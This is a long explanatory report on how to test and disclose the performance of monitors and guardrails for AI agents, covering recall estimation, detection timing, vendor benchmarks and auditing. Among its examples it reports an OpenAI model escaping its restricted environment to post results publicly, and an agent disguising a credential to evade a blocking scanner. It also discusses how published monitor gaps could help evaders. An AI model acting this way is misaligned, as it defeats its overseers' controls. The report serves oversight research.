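GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about offline monitoring of their internal agents. In 2026 it judged that outsiders couldn't tell from what was published how well either company's monitoring system works as a whole.

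Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks get past the later filters to a human reviewer. In the invented example, that would mean publishing the 95% figure but not the 80%.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently reported. As GovAI points out, this is weak evidence of high recall if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose there are 100 unsafe sessions and employees report the 20 most blatant ones. A monitor that catches those 20, plus 24 of the other 80, matches every employee report but has a recall of 44%.

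GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to the attacks that a real misaligned model might carry out.

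The first three figures can be multiplied together. In the invented example they would be 99.9%, 76% (the monitor and filters combined) and 90%, which again gives 68%. A company could publish them without revealing how its filters work. Separate coverage figures for each type of deployment matter because an average can hide a serious gap. If coding agents produce 99% of a company's traffic and the company monitors all of them, its overall coverage is 99% even if it monitors none of the agents that manage its servers.

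The fifth recommendation is the hardest to check. Someone who writes a test attack knows what the monitor looks for, while a real failure may be unlike anything the testers thought of. Companies could at least publish how they produced the attacks and report results separately for attacks modeled on real incidents.

None of the five recommendations covers the false alarm rate or the number of alerts per reviewer, so a company could do well on the second by sending nearly everything to review. Its reviewers would then have too little time for each session, which should lower the third figure, but only if they are tested under their normal workload. One objection to publishing coverage in detail is that it shows where nobody is watching. A company worried about that could give the details to an outside auditor and publish only a summary.

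### Estimating misses from unflagged sessions

To find out how many unsafe sessions a monitor misses in real use, someone has to review sessions it didn't flag, because tests with synthetic attacks can't show this.

Suppose reviewers have confirmed 1,000 unsafe sessions from a monitor's flags, and another ten million sessions are unflagged. The reviewers read 3,000 of the unflagged sessions at random and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 3/3,000 of the unflagged sessions, or 0.1%, could still be unsafe. That is about 10,000 misses, so the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. Lowering the limit to 100 misses would take 300,000 clean reviews, or 25,000 hours of reading at five minutes each.

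This also assumes that reviewers recognize every unsafe session they read. If they recognize only half, the limit is about 20,000 misses. If they mistakenly label one safe session unsafe, that would add about 3,300 misses to the estimate, because each session in the sample represents about that many sessions.

#### Reading more of the suspicious sessions

As when drawing a representative sample, reviewers can read more of the sessions that look suspicious and weight the results. With the unflagged sessions divided into groups, known as strata, the formula is:

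estimated misses = sum over the groups of (sessions in the group × share of reviewed sessions that were unsafe)

In this invented example, reviewers read 1,000 sessions from each of three groups:

| Suspicion score | Unflagged sessions | Unsafe among 1,000 reviewed | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Medium | 990,000 | 1 | 990 |
| Low | 9,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

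The reviewers have found 21 misses that the developers can study. If the estimated total of 1,190 misses is right, a simple random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 70% chance of containing none.

The table's total is much less certain than it looks. A single session accounts for 990 of the estimated misses, so finding a second one like it would have almost doubled the total. The low group adds even more uncertainty. None of the 1,000 sessions reviewed there were unsafe, but up to 0.3% of the group, or 27,000 sessions, could still be. That limit is higher than the 10,000 from the simple random sample because fewer of the reviews went to the group that contains most of the traffic. Lowering it to 10,000 would require reviewing 2,700 sessions from the low group in total and finding none unsafe.

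How to divide the reviews therefore depends on their purpose. Developers who want examples to learn from should concentrate on suspicious sessions, while a company that wants to publish an upper limit on misses has to read mostly sessions that look harmless. Reviewers can also group sessions by something other than the monitor's score, which is low for the unsafe sessions it misses. Sessions in which an agent had access to production systems, for example, are worth sampling at a higher rate whatever their score.

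#### Comparing independent detectors

Testers can also estimate a monitor's recall from its overlap with a second detector, as they can with flaws that tools and reviewers find separately. The estimate is too high if both find blatant cases more easily, as with this invented monitor and these user complaints:

| | Blatant | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sessions | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found by the monitor | 180 | 160 | 340 |
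| Found through complaints | 100 | 15 | 115 |
| Found by both | 90 | 3 | 93 |

The overlap gives an estimated recall of 93/115, or 81%, and an estimated total of about 420 unsafe sessions (340 / 0.81), but the monitor's real recall is 34%. Estimating recall separately for the two types gives the right figures here, 90% and 20%, but the 20% is based on only 15 complaints. OpenAI's check against employee reports is the same calculation with complete overlap, and GovAI objects that employees and monitors may both notice the blatant cases.

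Detectors that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find previously unknown misbehavior from users' responses to a model. An angry reply can point to a problem that a monitor reading only the agent's actions would classify as harmless. But the user still has to notice that something is wrong, and an agent that runs overnight may get no reply.

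Activation probes are another possible second detector, because they read a model's internal activity instead of its text. To compare them with a monitor, testers have to run both on the same sessions. If the monitor reads only the sessions the probes pass on, it can't reveal anything the probes missed. A company with such a system can also send the monitor a random sample of the sessions the probes didn't pass on.

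### Whether the alarm comes in time

How quickly a company has to act depends on the harm. To stop an agent from deleting a backup, the company has to decide before the command runs, while sabotage of a month-long research project may still be reversible days later.

OpenAI's July account describes a model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules said to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. An alert during the hour of attempts could have prevented this.

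For offline monitors, companies can report the time from the unsafe action to a human decision. The time to an alert leaves out any wait in a queue before a person reviews the alert. If an agent works for three days and the monitor reads the transcript only after the session ends, a decision reported as "within 30 minutes" could come 30 minutes after the session but three days after the action.

An average delay leaves out the attacks that nobody caught. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted attacks, half of them within 20 minutes, the median delay is 20 minutes, but they catch only 30% of all the attacks that fast. The share of all attacks caught within a fixed time is a better measure because every missed attack lowers it.

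#### Stopping a session before the harmful step

For a guardrail, the order of steps matters more than elapsed minutes. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure the share of unsafe sessions that a guardrail interrupts strictly before the first step that would cause concrete harm. Their guardrail keeps a running summary of the session and predicts how each proposed action would change it. It can stop an action because the action is dangerous or because risk has built up over several steps.

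They trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on part of SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which steps that look harmless add up to a violation. They then tested it on the rest of SafetyDrift and, without changing the thresholds, on other benchmarks, including ASSE-Security:

| | SafetyDrift | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sessions flagged at any step | 96.3% | 77.2% |
| Unsafe sessions interrupted before the first harmful step | 96.3% | 34.8% |
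| Safe sessions flagged | 3.7% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard interrupted every flagged session early. But the percentages suggest that this test had only 27 unsafe sessions, of which DreamGuard flagged 26.

The 34.8% on ASSE-Security may greatly understate how often DreamGuard stopped harm in time, because it counts only interruptions before the harmful step. In one session from that benchmark, an agent plans a server upgrade whose last step is a dangerous firmware command that an attacker has slipped in. DreamGuard let the harmless steps pass and blocked the command before it ran, as a guardrail should, but this doesn't count toward the 34.8%. The share of sessions that DreamGuard stopped in time is between 34.8% and 77.2%, depending on how many of the other flags came at the harmful step rather than later. A more useful measure for guardrails would count interruptions at or before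 the first harmful step.

A program that stopped every session at the first step would also score 100% on early interruption. Lin and colleagues tested a version of DreamGuard that skipped the first phase of training. It interrupted 63.0% of the unsafe ASSE-Security sessions early, almost twice as many as the full version, but it also flagged 92.0% of the safe ones. TRACES, a competing guardrail, interrupted 48.4% of the unsafe sessions early, which is also more than the full DreamGuard, and flagged 36.1% of the safe ones. As with recall, a fair comparison requires the same false alarm rate.

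Lin and colleagues also report how many steps of warning the guardrails gave, which they define as an average over the sessions interrupted early. That average can't be less than one step, but DreamGuard's on ASSE-Security is 0.61, so the calculation must have included other sessions. If it included all the unsafe sessions, the average warning in those interrupted early was about 1.8 steps.

With so little warning, a one-step labeling error can turn a success into a failure. Two people independently marked the first harmful step in each session. On ASSE-Security, they chose the same step 79.6% of the time and were within one step 89.6% of the time. Testers should therefore also report how much the result changes if the labeled step moves by one.

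The guardrail's speed matters because the agent has to wait for each verdict. DreamGuard took an average of 0.025 seconds per check, while GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about each action, took about 6 seconds. Over 100 checks, DreamGuard would add 2.5 seconds and GuardAgent about 10 minutes. A company that finds 10 minutes unacceptable may check fewer actions, which lowers coverage.

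#### What the agent does after a block

Recorded sessions can't show what happens after an interruption. In another incident from OpenAI's July account, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the agent, which then disguised the credential so the scanner would no longer detect it. A test on recordings would have counted the block as a success.

Lin and colleagues therefore also ran guardrails alongside a live agent built on GPT-5.1, on 100 cases with simulated tools. Without a guardrail, the agent stayed safe in 9 of the 48 unsafe cases. With DreamGuard, it stayed safe in 35. The published safety rate of 73% includes cases the agent would have handled safely anyway, so a better estimate of the guardrail's effect is that it prevented 26 of the 39 failures seen without it, about two-thirds. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without it.

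## Who runs the test and who may publish the result

Many published detection rates for agent monitors come from the companies that built the monitors. Vendors of security tools also test and advertise their own products, and in 2015 one such advertisement set off a public dispute over the OWASP Benchmark.

### The Contrast Security dispute

Contrast Security sells an interactive testing tool, which places sensors inside a web application and follows visitors' data while the program runs. In its September 2015 press release *US Department of Homeland Security-funded project documents weak performance*, the company announced that the tool was 92% accurate on the benchmark. The best static analysis tools scored 33%, and the best scanners that probe a website from outside scored 18%. Anyone who read only the headline could have mistaken the announcement for a government finding.

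The word "accurate" was also misleading because these scores are Youden indexes (recall minus the false alarm rate), on which guessing scores 0, not 50. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and harmless cases, a tool that scores 33 classifies about two-thirds of them correctly, and one that scores 92 classifies 96% correctly.

Contrast still had a good case. The test programs, the answers and the scoring software were public, so anyone with a copy of a tool could repeat the test. Jeff Williams, the company's technology chief, said in an argument with a rival at HP, "You don't have to trust vendor claims" (Williams (2015), in *Why It’s Insane To Trust Static Analysis*). The high score also had a technical reason. A static analysis tool has to work out from the code where a visitor's text might go, while Contrast's product tracks where it does go. Contrast Security's *Accurately Assessing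 AppSec with the OWASP Benchmark Project* (2016) also defends letting a false alarm cancel out a real flaw, on the grounds that both take about as long to check.

Another vendor, Veracode, replied within days. It disclosed that it resold Contrast's product, so it had reasons both to praise and to criticize the product. It mainly objected that interactive testing can find flaws only in code that runs, and the benchmark came with a script that filled in every form in the application. Real testers reach less of the code. Veracode suggested multiplying the score by the share of code they might realistically reach, such as 65%. That would lower Contrast's 92 to about 60, which is still almost twice the best static score.

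Veracode also complained that vendors were comparing scores from different versions of the benchmark, one with about 21,000 cases and one with fewer than 3,000. Contrast mentioned the 21,000 cases in its press release, but its product needs a running web application, and only the smaller version could run as one. Contrast says OWASP picked the smaller set at random from the larger one, so the mix of versions probably explains little of a 59-point gap.

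A more serious limitation was that the test programs were all Java web pages. Veracode pointed out that interactive testing misses some kinds of flaw, such as passwords written into the code, and is a poor fit for mobile apps and many older programs. A buyer with that sort of software would learn little from the 92%.

Contrast also had close ties to OWASP that the press release did not mention. It had become a premier corporate member in January 2015, and OWASP (2015) describes Williams as a cofounder of both organizations. Williams had started a company with Dave Wichers, who led the benchmark project, and the two had run OWASP together. Williams said he had not been part of OWASP since 2012 and rarely saw Wichers anymore. These ties do not prove that anyone designed the test to suit the product.

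OWASP's board met the project's leaders and the vendor in October, and on December 9 it returned the benchmark to incubator status, the category for early projects. The project would stay there until it had several community supporters and was independent of vendors. OWASP (2016) called the benchmark worth developing but said the board was "not comfortable" with the use of an early and technically limited project to promote a vendor's tool. The board did not say the scores were wrong, and a year later Contrast was advertising a score of 100%.

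(The Contrast tool that found only one of 165 real vulnerabilities in the 2023 Java study was a static analyzer, so that result is not evidence against this product.)

### Licenses that forbid publishing results

Contrast compared its own tool with the "most accurate commercial" static tool without naming it. OWASP had published scores for free tools, but for six commercial ones it gave only an average and anonymous scorecards. OWASP explains that a commercial tool's license may forbid publishing the tool's results.

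Such terms come from database software. In the early 1980s David DeWitt and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin measured the speed of several database products and published the results by name, and Oracle's product was very slow. According to Dyck's *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (2002), DeWitt later recalled that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of DeWitt's department and said, "You have to fire this guy", which the university did not do. Oracle then added a license term against publishing benchmark results, and most other database vendors adopted what became known as the DeWitt clause, according to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). Microsoft and Sybase had one by 2003, according to Moran's *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (2003).

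In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt argues that the test mattered because it named products. Vendors wasted some effort on "benchmark wars", but they also fixed their products' weaknesses, and the large differences he had measured in 1983 gradually disappeared. He and his colleagues then produced two more benchmarks, for databases with many simultaneous users. To avoid another fight, they tested only one system, and vendors ignored the results. DeWitt later considered this caution a mistake.

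Vendors can fairly object that an outsider may set up their product badly, and that a bad score is hard to correct once it is public. Publishing the details of the test with the score solves most of this problem. OWASP asks anyone who publishes a score to state the tool's version, its configuration and any changes to its rules, and to give steps for repeating the test, which lets a vendor point out a wrong setting.

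When publication depends on the vendor's consent, the public scores are also unrepresentative. Suppose six tools score 15, 20, 25, 30, 60 and 80, and only the makers of the best two agree to publication. Readers see an average of 70, while the average of all six is 38. Contrast's 2016 brief names no other commercial vendor that had let OWASP publish its results, although HP had released some of its own results itself.

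An anonymous average is also useful in advertising. Qwiet AI reports that its static analyzer beat the commercial average by 45 points and was the only commercial static product to find every flaw in the benchmark. It had a false alarm rate of 25%. A buyer can't look up which products are in the average, or whether the one they already own did better on the flaws they care about.

Some vendors have dropped these clauses, as Databricks did in 2021, but Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors still restrict comparisons.

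### Why NIST would not rank tools

NIST, a public agency, ran the Static Analysis Tool Expositions for years but refused to publish a ranking of tools run on the same programs. After the first exposition, in 2008, it warned readers not to use its analysis to rate or choose tools, because researchers had no agreed set of measures that covered all aspects of performance. A ranking would also have contained the errors people made when judging the tools' warnings. Steve Christey of the research organization MITRE, who had judged many of the warnings, called the human analysis "neither reliable nor repeatable" (Christey 2008).

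NIST also needed toolmakers to take part. *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) V* explains that, from the fifth round, the organizers would stop releasing the tools' output "in order to encourage wider participation". If a toolmaker withdrew before the deadline, NIST would not reveal that it had signed up. Toolmakers could still publish their own results. These rules probably brought in more tools, but they let a company advertise a good result and withhold a bad one. The US National Security Agency was similarly cautious in its study of static analysis tools. The slides from AppSec USA (2011) list the tools by number and say that the study does not try to choose the best.

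In its report on the sixth round, NIST (2023) advises buyers to try tools on their own code before relying on them. The round also tested the plan to plant realistic flaws in real programs. Tools did not find the planted flaws at the same rate as existing ones, and NIST concluded that the planted flaws needed to be improved.

### A vendor compares its guardrail with three rivals

When neutral testers can't or won't name products, buyers have to rely on comparisons by vendors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, tested their own company's product, DKnownAI Guard, against guardrails from Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard came first, as Endor Labs did in its own benchmark of code scanners.

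The testers drew 1,018 entries at random from eight public datasets. All of the entries came with labels that marked them as malicious or harmful. The company's reviewers read each one and decided that 166 posed no actual threat in real business use, so a guardrail should let them pass. The other 852 stayed harmful. The counts are from the study, and the F1 scores follow from them:

| Guardrail | Harmful entries flagged, of 852 | Acceptable entries passed, of 166 | F1 |
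|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) | 0.97 |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) | 0.96 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) | 0.92 |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) | 0.90 |
| A program that flags everything | 852 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0.91 |

A program that flags everything would have a higher F1 than Azure's product, because 84% of the entries are harmful. The company sensibly reported the two rates separately instead of F1.

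DKnownAI ranked first on acceptable entries by one entry, with 150 to AWS's 149. With only 166 entries, the 95% confidence interval for its 90.4% score is about 85% to 94%, which includes the results of all three rivals. The company still cites this result as proof of a "superior ability" to recognize borderline cases.

DKnownAI missed 30 harmful entries and Lakera missed 40. Whether luck could explain the difference depends on how many entries both products missed, which the company did not publish. If Lakera missed the same 30 plus ten more, luck is a very unlikely explanation. If they missed no entries in common, there is more than a 25% chance that two equally good guardrails would differ by at least ten.

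#### The labels and the conversion rule

The new labels look reasonable, since each rival passed at least 85% of the 166 entries and no more than about 16% of the rest. But they increase DKnownAI's lead. Under the original labels, it would have caught 838 of the 1,018 entries and Lakera 833, a lead half as large. The company lists the relabeling as a step before the guardrails ran, so the reviewers may not have seen any verdicts. But they worked for a company that had already decided, when it built its product, what counts as a threat. The study does not report the number of reviewers or how often they agreed.

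The company also decided how to turn its rivals' outputs into verdicts. Azure's product rates the severity of harmful content, and the company counted any rating above zero as a block. Lakera's product gives a confidence level, and the company counted only the top two levels as blocks. This meant that Azure was scored at its most sensitive setting for harmful content and Lakera at a more lenient one.

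A different rule could have changed the ranking. Lakera needed to catch 11 more harmful entries to pass DKnownAI, and it may have detected, at lower confidence levels, some of the 40 it missed. Counting those detections would also have produced more false alarms. Azure had less to gain, because it came last on harmful entries even with the sensitive setting. The rule for Lakera is defensible because Lakera advises customers to start with a lenient policy.

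#### What the test leaves out

Even the acceptable entries in the test came from collections of attacks. Without ordinary harmless inputs, the test can't be used to estimate how often any of these products would interrupt normal work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are much more common on borderline entries, and they attribute some guardrails' low scores to the data rather than the products. In their conclusion, however, they attribute Azure's low score to a common deficiency in guardrails.

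The test also does not measure how well the products monitor what agents do. Its entries are inputs such as attack prompts and toxic questions, not sessions in which an agent deletes a file or sends an email.

The study still discloses more than most advertising. It names the rivals and the datasets, gives counts as well as percentages, states the conversion rule for all four products, and reports that even the winner blocked about 10% of the acceptable entries. Those details made it possible to identify the weaknesses above. The main omissions are the list of entries with their new labels, the product versions and settings, and whether DKnownAI used any of the eight datasets in development.

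### Companies that test their own monitors

AI companies have a better reason than most vendors to test their own monitors, because only they have realistic data. Recorded agent sessions contain private code, passwords and business plans, so a company can't simply publish them. Some monitors also read a model's internal activity, which outsiders can't access. Anthropic's test on 52 real overeager actions would have been very hard for anyone else to run.

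Outsiders can't check the labels in such a test, however, and a few labels can change the result substantially. The guardrail missed about nine of the 52 actions. If a second reader decided that the user had given permission in four of those nine cases, they would no longer count as unsafe, and recall would rise from 83% to 90%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic made such choices in its own favor, and it published an unflattering miss rate of 17%. But readers have to trust its judgment on consent, the question that was hardest for its guardrail.

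They also have to trust that the company would have published the result even if it had been worse, and that it is not the best of several attempts.

### What publication could reveal to attackers

Companies can argue that publishing test results helps people who want to avoid detection. The strength of this argument depends on what they publish. Suppose a company announces that its monitor misses 60% of data leaks when the agent splits the data across many small messages. An attacker would then know what to try, and so might a later model if the announcement ends up in its training data. The monitor's instructions and examples of missed attacks would be even more useful to both.

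Publishing an overall recall of 70% on 200 cases, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, gives an attacker relatively little help. The same goes for how many people labeled the cases, how often they agreed and how the company chose the threshold. Security is a weak reason to withhold these facts. Results for each broad type of unsafe behavior are a harder case, because they show where the detector is weak but not how to exploit it.

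Secrecy also protects some detectors more than others. Anyone can buy access to a commercial guardrail and try attacks until one gets through, so hiding its average scores does little to protect it. Outsiders can't probe a monitor of a company's internal agents like this, so the case for keeping its weaknesses private is stronger. The company could still describe a weakness after fixing it. METR's outside test has already made public some gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

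The drawback of secrecy is that a company with a poor monitor can give the same reason for withholding its results as a company with a good one.

### Disclosure, neutral testers and auditors

There are three main ways to make self-testing more trustworthy:

| | Who chooses the cases and labels | Access to real sessions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing alone | The company | Yes | Readers can check almost nothing |
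| Self-testing with disclosure | The company | Yes | Readers can check the method but not the labels |
| Neutral test body | The test body | Usually no | Companies may refuse to take part or to be named |
| Outside auditor | The auditor, if the contract allows it | Yes | The company hires the auditor and may limit what it examines |

Disclosure is the easiest option, and the DKnownAI study shows how much readers can learn from a few counts and a conversion rule. Publishing the figures GovAI recommends on coverage, detection and review would similarly help readers understand internal monitoring. But outsiders can't find a mistake in a transcript they aren't allowed to read, even if the company publishes these figures.

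A neutral body is best suited to testing guardrails that many customers buy, because it can run all of them on the same cases at the same false alarm rate. It is less useful for testing internal monitors, which companies build for their own agents and tools. A government body can also come under pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US Commerce Department's AI center have been reporting informally to a White House office. This arrangement has raised concerns about the center's independence.

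For internal monitors, an auditor is the better choice because it can read real sessions under a confidentiality agreement. Its independence depends on the contract. If the company picks the 500 sessions it hands over, the auditor can check the labels but cannot tell what the company left out. The contract should let the auditor draw its own sample, including sessions the monitor did not flag, and publish its main findings without the company's approval.

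### The White House timetable

Auditors are about to become more common. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that companies would set up internal controls and ways to detect problems, outside auditors would review them, and boards of directors would read the auditors' reports.

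The accord had no dates, but on December 3 the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

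The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that no date exists by which the auditors must finish their work.

Monitors of AI agents appear to fall within the timetable, although the published commitments don't name them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. To do that, a company would probably have to watch what its agents do.

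The published commitments do not include measuring the monitors' miss rate or false alarm rate, or publishing the auditors' reports. The companies also write their own minimum standards. An auditor could confirm that a company runs a monitor on its agents and meets its own standard without testing how many unsafe actions the monitor misses.

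## A worked evaluation of one monitor

An invented company is deciding whether to replace version 2 of its monitor with version 3. Each week, its coding agents produce 200,000 transcripts and its reviewers can read 100 alerts. The company's results below are also invented, and the confidence intervals are calculated from the invented counts.

### Writing the claim and fixing the flag rate

Before running anything, the company writes down the claim it wants to test:

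> Version 3 of the monitor flags more unsafe sessions than version 2 when each may raise at most 100 alerts per 200,000 sessions. Both read the complete transcript after a session ends. The claim covers four kinds of harm: destroying data, sending data outside the company, weakening security and bypassing review.

The company adapted this list from the default rules of Anthropic's guardrail. Under those rules, weakening security includes switching off logging, and bypassing review includes pushing changes straight to a project's main code. Anthropic also has rules against running untrusted code and searching for usable passwords. The company leaves these out because it has a separate tool for them, so its results won't apply to either behavior.

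A claim also has to state what the monitor receives. Anthropic's guardrail doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, since users can review and undo those. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports an outside test of this guardrail on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which led to 253 actions that changed something. The miss rate was much higher than Anthropic's 17%, partly because of file edits that the guardrail never checked. The two rates also measure different things, since Anthropic's came from 52 actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

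The review budget determines the flag rate, which is 100 / 200,000, or 0.05%. Alerts vary from week to week, so a threshold that gave exactly 100 in one week would give more than 100 in about half of later weeks. The company therefore aims for 80. If alerts occur independently, about one week in twenty will still go over 100. (If alerts could wait until the end of the week, reviewers could read the 100 transcripts with the highest scores, and the company wouldn't need a threshold.)

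### Three test sets for three questions

| Test set | Contents | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Generated cases | 300 unsafe transcripts from 30 scenarios, and 90 safe ones in which the user had authorized the same actions | Which kinds of harm does the monitor miss, and is version 3 better than version 2? |
| Past incidents | 40 real sessions in which an agent did harm | Would the monitor have caught what has already gone wrong here? |
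| Ordinary traffic | All 200,000 transcripts from one week | How many alerts does the monitor raise, and how many are false? |

Each generated scenario is a task with a trap, such as a cleanup job in a folder that holds the only copy of a backup. The testers write 30 scenarios, vary the details of each, and record agents working on them in a copy of the company's systems.

The testers can use only 40 of the 61 entries in the incident log. The developers used 13 of the others as examples in the monitor's instructions. The remaining 8 were found only because version 2 flagged them, so including them would give version 2 automatic credit.

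The company reports its results on the three sets separately, as Anthropic did for its guardrail. That guardrail missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to send data out, but 17% of the real cases.

For ordinary traffic, the rule of three says how many safe transcripts the company needs, at a minimum, to show that the false alarm rate is below 0.05%: about 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000, without a single false alarm. In practice, 6,000 is enough only for a monitor whose rate is much lower than 0.05%. A monitor that raises 80 alerts per 200,000 transcripts, nearly all of them false, would raise 2.4 in 6,000 on average and would have only about a 9% chance of raising none. The company avoids this problem by using a whole week of traffic and reading only the flagged transcripts.

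### Labeling the transcripts

Two people label each generated transcript, past incident and alert separately, without seeing the monitor's score. They use a written policy with a scale from 0 to 3, adapted from the one that Mohl and colleagues used for flaws in benchmarks:

- 0: no sign of a violation
- 1: a possible violation, but the evidence is inconclusive
- 2: a clear violation that did no damage
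- 3: a clear violation that did damage

Scores of 2 and 3 count as unsafe. If the labelers can't agree whether a transcript is unsafe, it goes into a separate disputed group. The testers keep generating transcripts until each scenario has ten that both labelers call unsafe. By then, they also have 36 disputed transcripts.

A flag anywhere in an unsafe session counts as a hit, because a reviewer will read the whole session. Testers with a stricter rule should read the near misses before they trust a low score. *Proof, Not Promises*, a post by engineers at the payments company Block, describes three configurations of the static analysis tool CodeQL that all flagged a real vulnerability but scored zero. They had flagged it in a shared function that was missing from the answer sheet, and all three got credit once the engineers added that location. The vulnerability had reached users because the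 company had never scanned that code.

### Freezing the monitor and setting thresholds

The company then freezes version 3, including its underlying model, its instructions and the choice of which parts of the transcript it receives. The company runs both versions on one week of traffic and sets each version's threshold so that 80 transcripts score above it. It then runs the test on a later week to check that the thresholds still work.

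Labels sometimes need correcting after a test. Block's test software records the versions of the labels and the scoring program with every result, and warns users who compare results from different versions. It also stores the original findings, so engineers can rescore every earlier run in seconds after a correction. Block advises keeping the labels out of any folder the detector can read, since a scanner built on a language model might open the file that contains them.

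### Baselines and repeated runs

Simple baselines show how much of a score comes from the monitor's intelligence. The company includes three:

- Version 2, which shows whether the new version is an improvement.
- A list of suspicious commands, such as those that delete folders, force changes through or skip checks. Each command has a weight, and the testers set a threshold that gives 80 alerts.
- Flagging everything, which would show reviewers only about 0.05% of the unsafe sessions, because they can read just 100 of the 200,000 alerts.

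The keyword list takes an afternoon to write and may do surprisingly well. In Advani's study, the small detector that clearly beat AI judges relied mostly on word frequencies.

A monitor built on a language model can also give different verdicts on the same transcript, so the testers run version 3 five times on the generated cases. The first run is the headline result, because in daily use the monitor processes each transcript only once. The five runs flag 198, 195, 201, 197 and 199 of the 300 unsafe transcripts, so recall stays between 65% and 67%. Verdicts on individual transcripts are less stable. Version 3 flags 180 transcripts in every run, 84 in none and 36 in only some. Counting a transcript as caught if any run flagged it would raise recall to 72%, but the company would have to run the monitor five times on all its traffic and handle the extra false alarms.

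Block's engineers saw this instability when they tested three sets of instructions for a scanner built on a language model, running each set three times on two applications. On one application, the default instructions had the best F1, 88% against 79% for each of the others. But with those instructions, the scanner found a serious flaw that lets attackers forge login tokens in only some of the runs. A single run could have made the scanner look reliable on that flaw.

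Repeated runs can't make up for having too few cases. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models each judge the same answers ten times. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudges an answer once usually misjudges it again.

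### How much 300 related transcripts are worth

These are the invented results of the first run. Each number is how many of a scenario's ten unsafe transcripts the monitor flagged, with the scenarios in the same order for both versions:

| Kind of harm | Version 3 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying data | 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 6, 4 | 9, 9, 7, 8, 7, 6, 3, 3 |
| Sending data outside | 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 6 | 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 6, 4 |
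| Weakening security | 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 8, 7, 8, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Bypassing review | 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 6, 4, 1, 1, 0 |

Version 3 flagged 198 of 300 transcripts, or 66%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 61% to 71% if the transcripts were independent, but they clearly aren't. Version 3 flags nearly everything in some scenarios and nearly nothing in others, so a tester who sees it miss the first few transcripts of a scenario can guess the rest.

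The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike results from the same scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different scenarios, and 1 if all ten are always the same. To see its effect, give each transcript a result of 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 if it doesn't, and let σ² be the variance of one result. For *N* independent transcripts, the variance of measured recall is σ²/*N*. Within a scenario, however, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of results adds *ρ*σ² to the variance of their sum, which is

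*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρ*σ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Adding up the scenarios and dividing by *N*² gives the variance of measured recall:

(σ²/*N*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

The factor in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing *N* by it gives the number of independent transcripts that would carry the same information. With ten transcripts per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 transcripts carry as much information as 300 / 5.5 ≈ 55 independent ones.

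A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for AI systems, though it is high by the standards of other fields. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which uses the same formula for students taught in groups, gives a usual range of 0 to 0.2. Testers should estimate the correlation from their own results; the counts in the table give about 0.48.

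The formula also shows where extra work pays off. With a correlation of 0.5:

| Scenarios | Transcripts per scenario | Total transcripts | Worth this many independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 45 |
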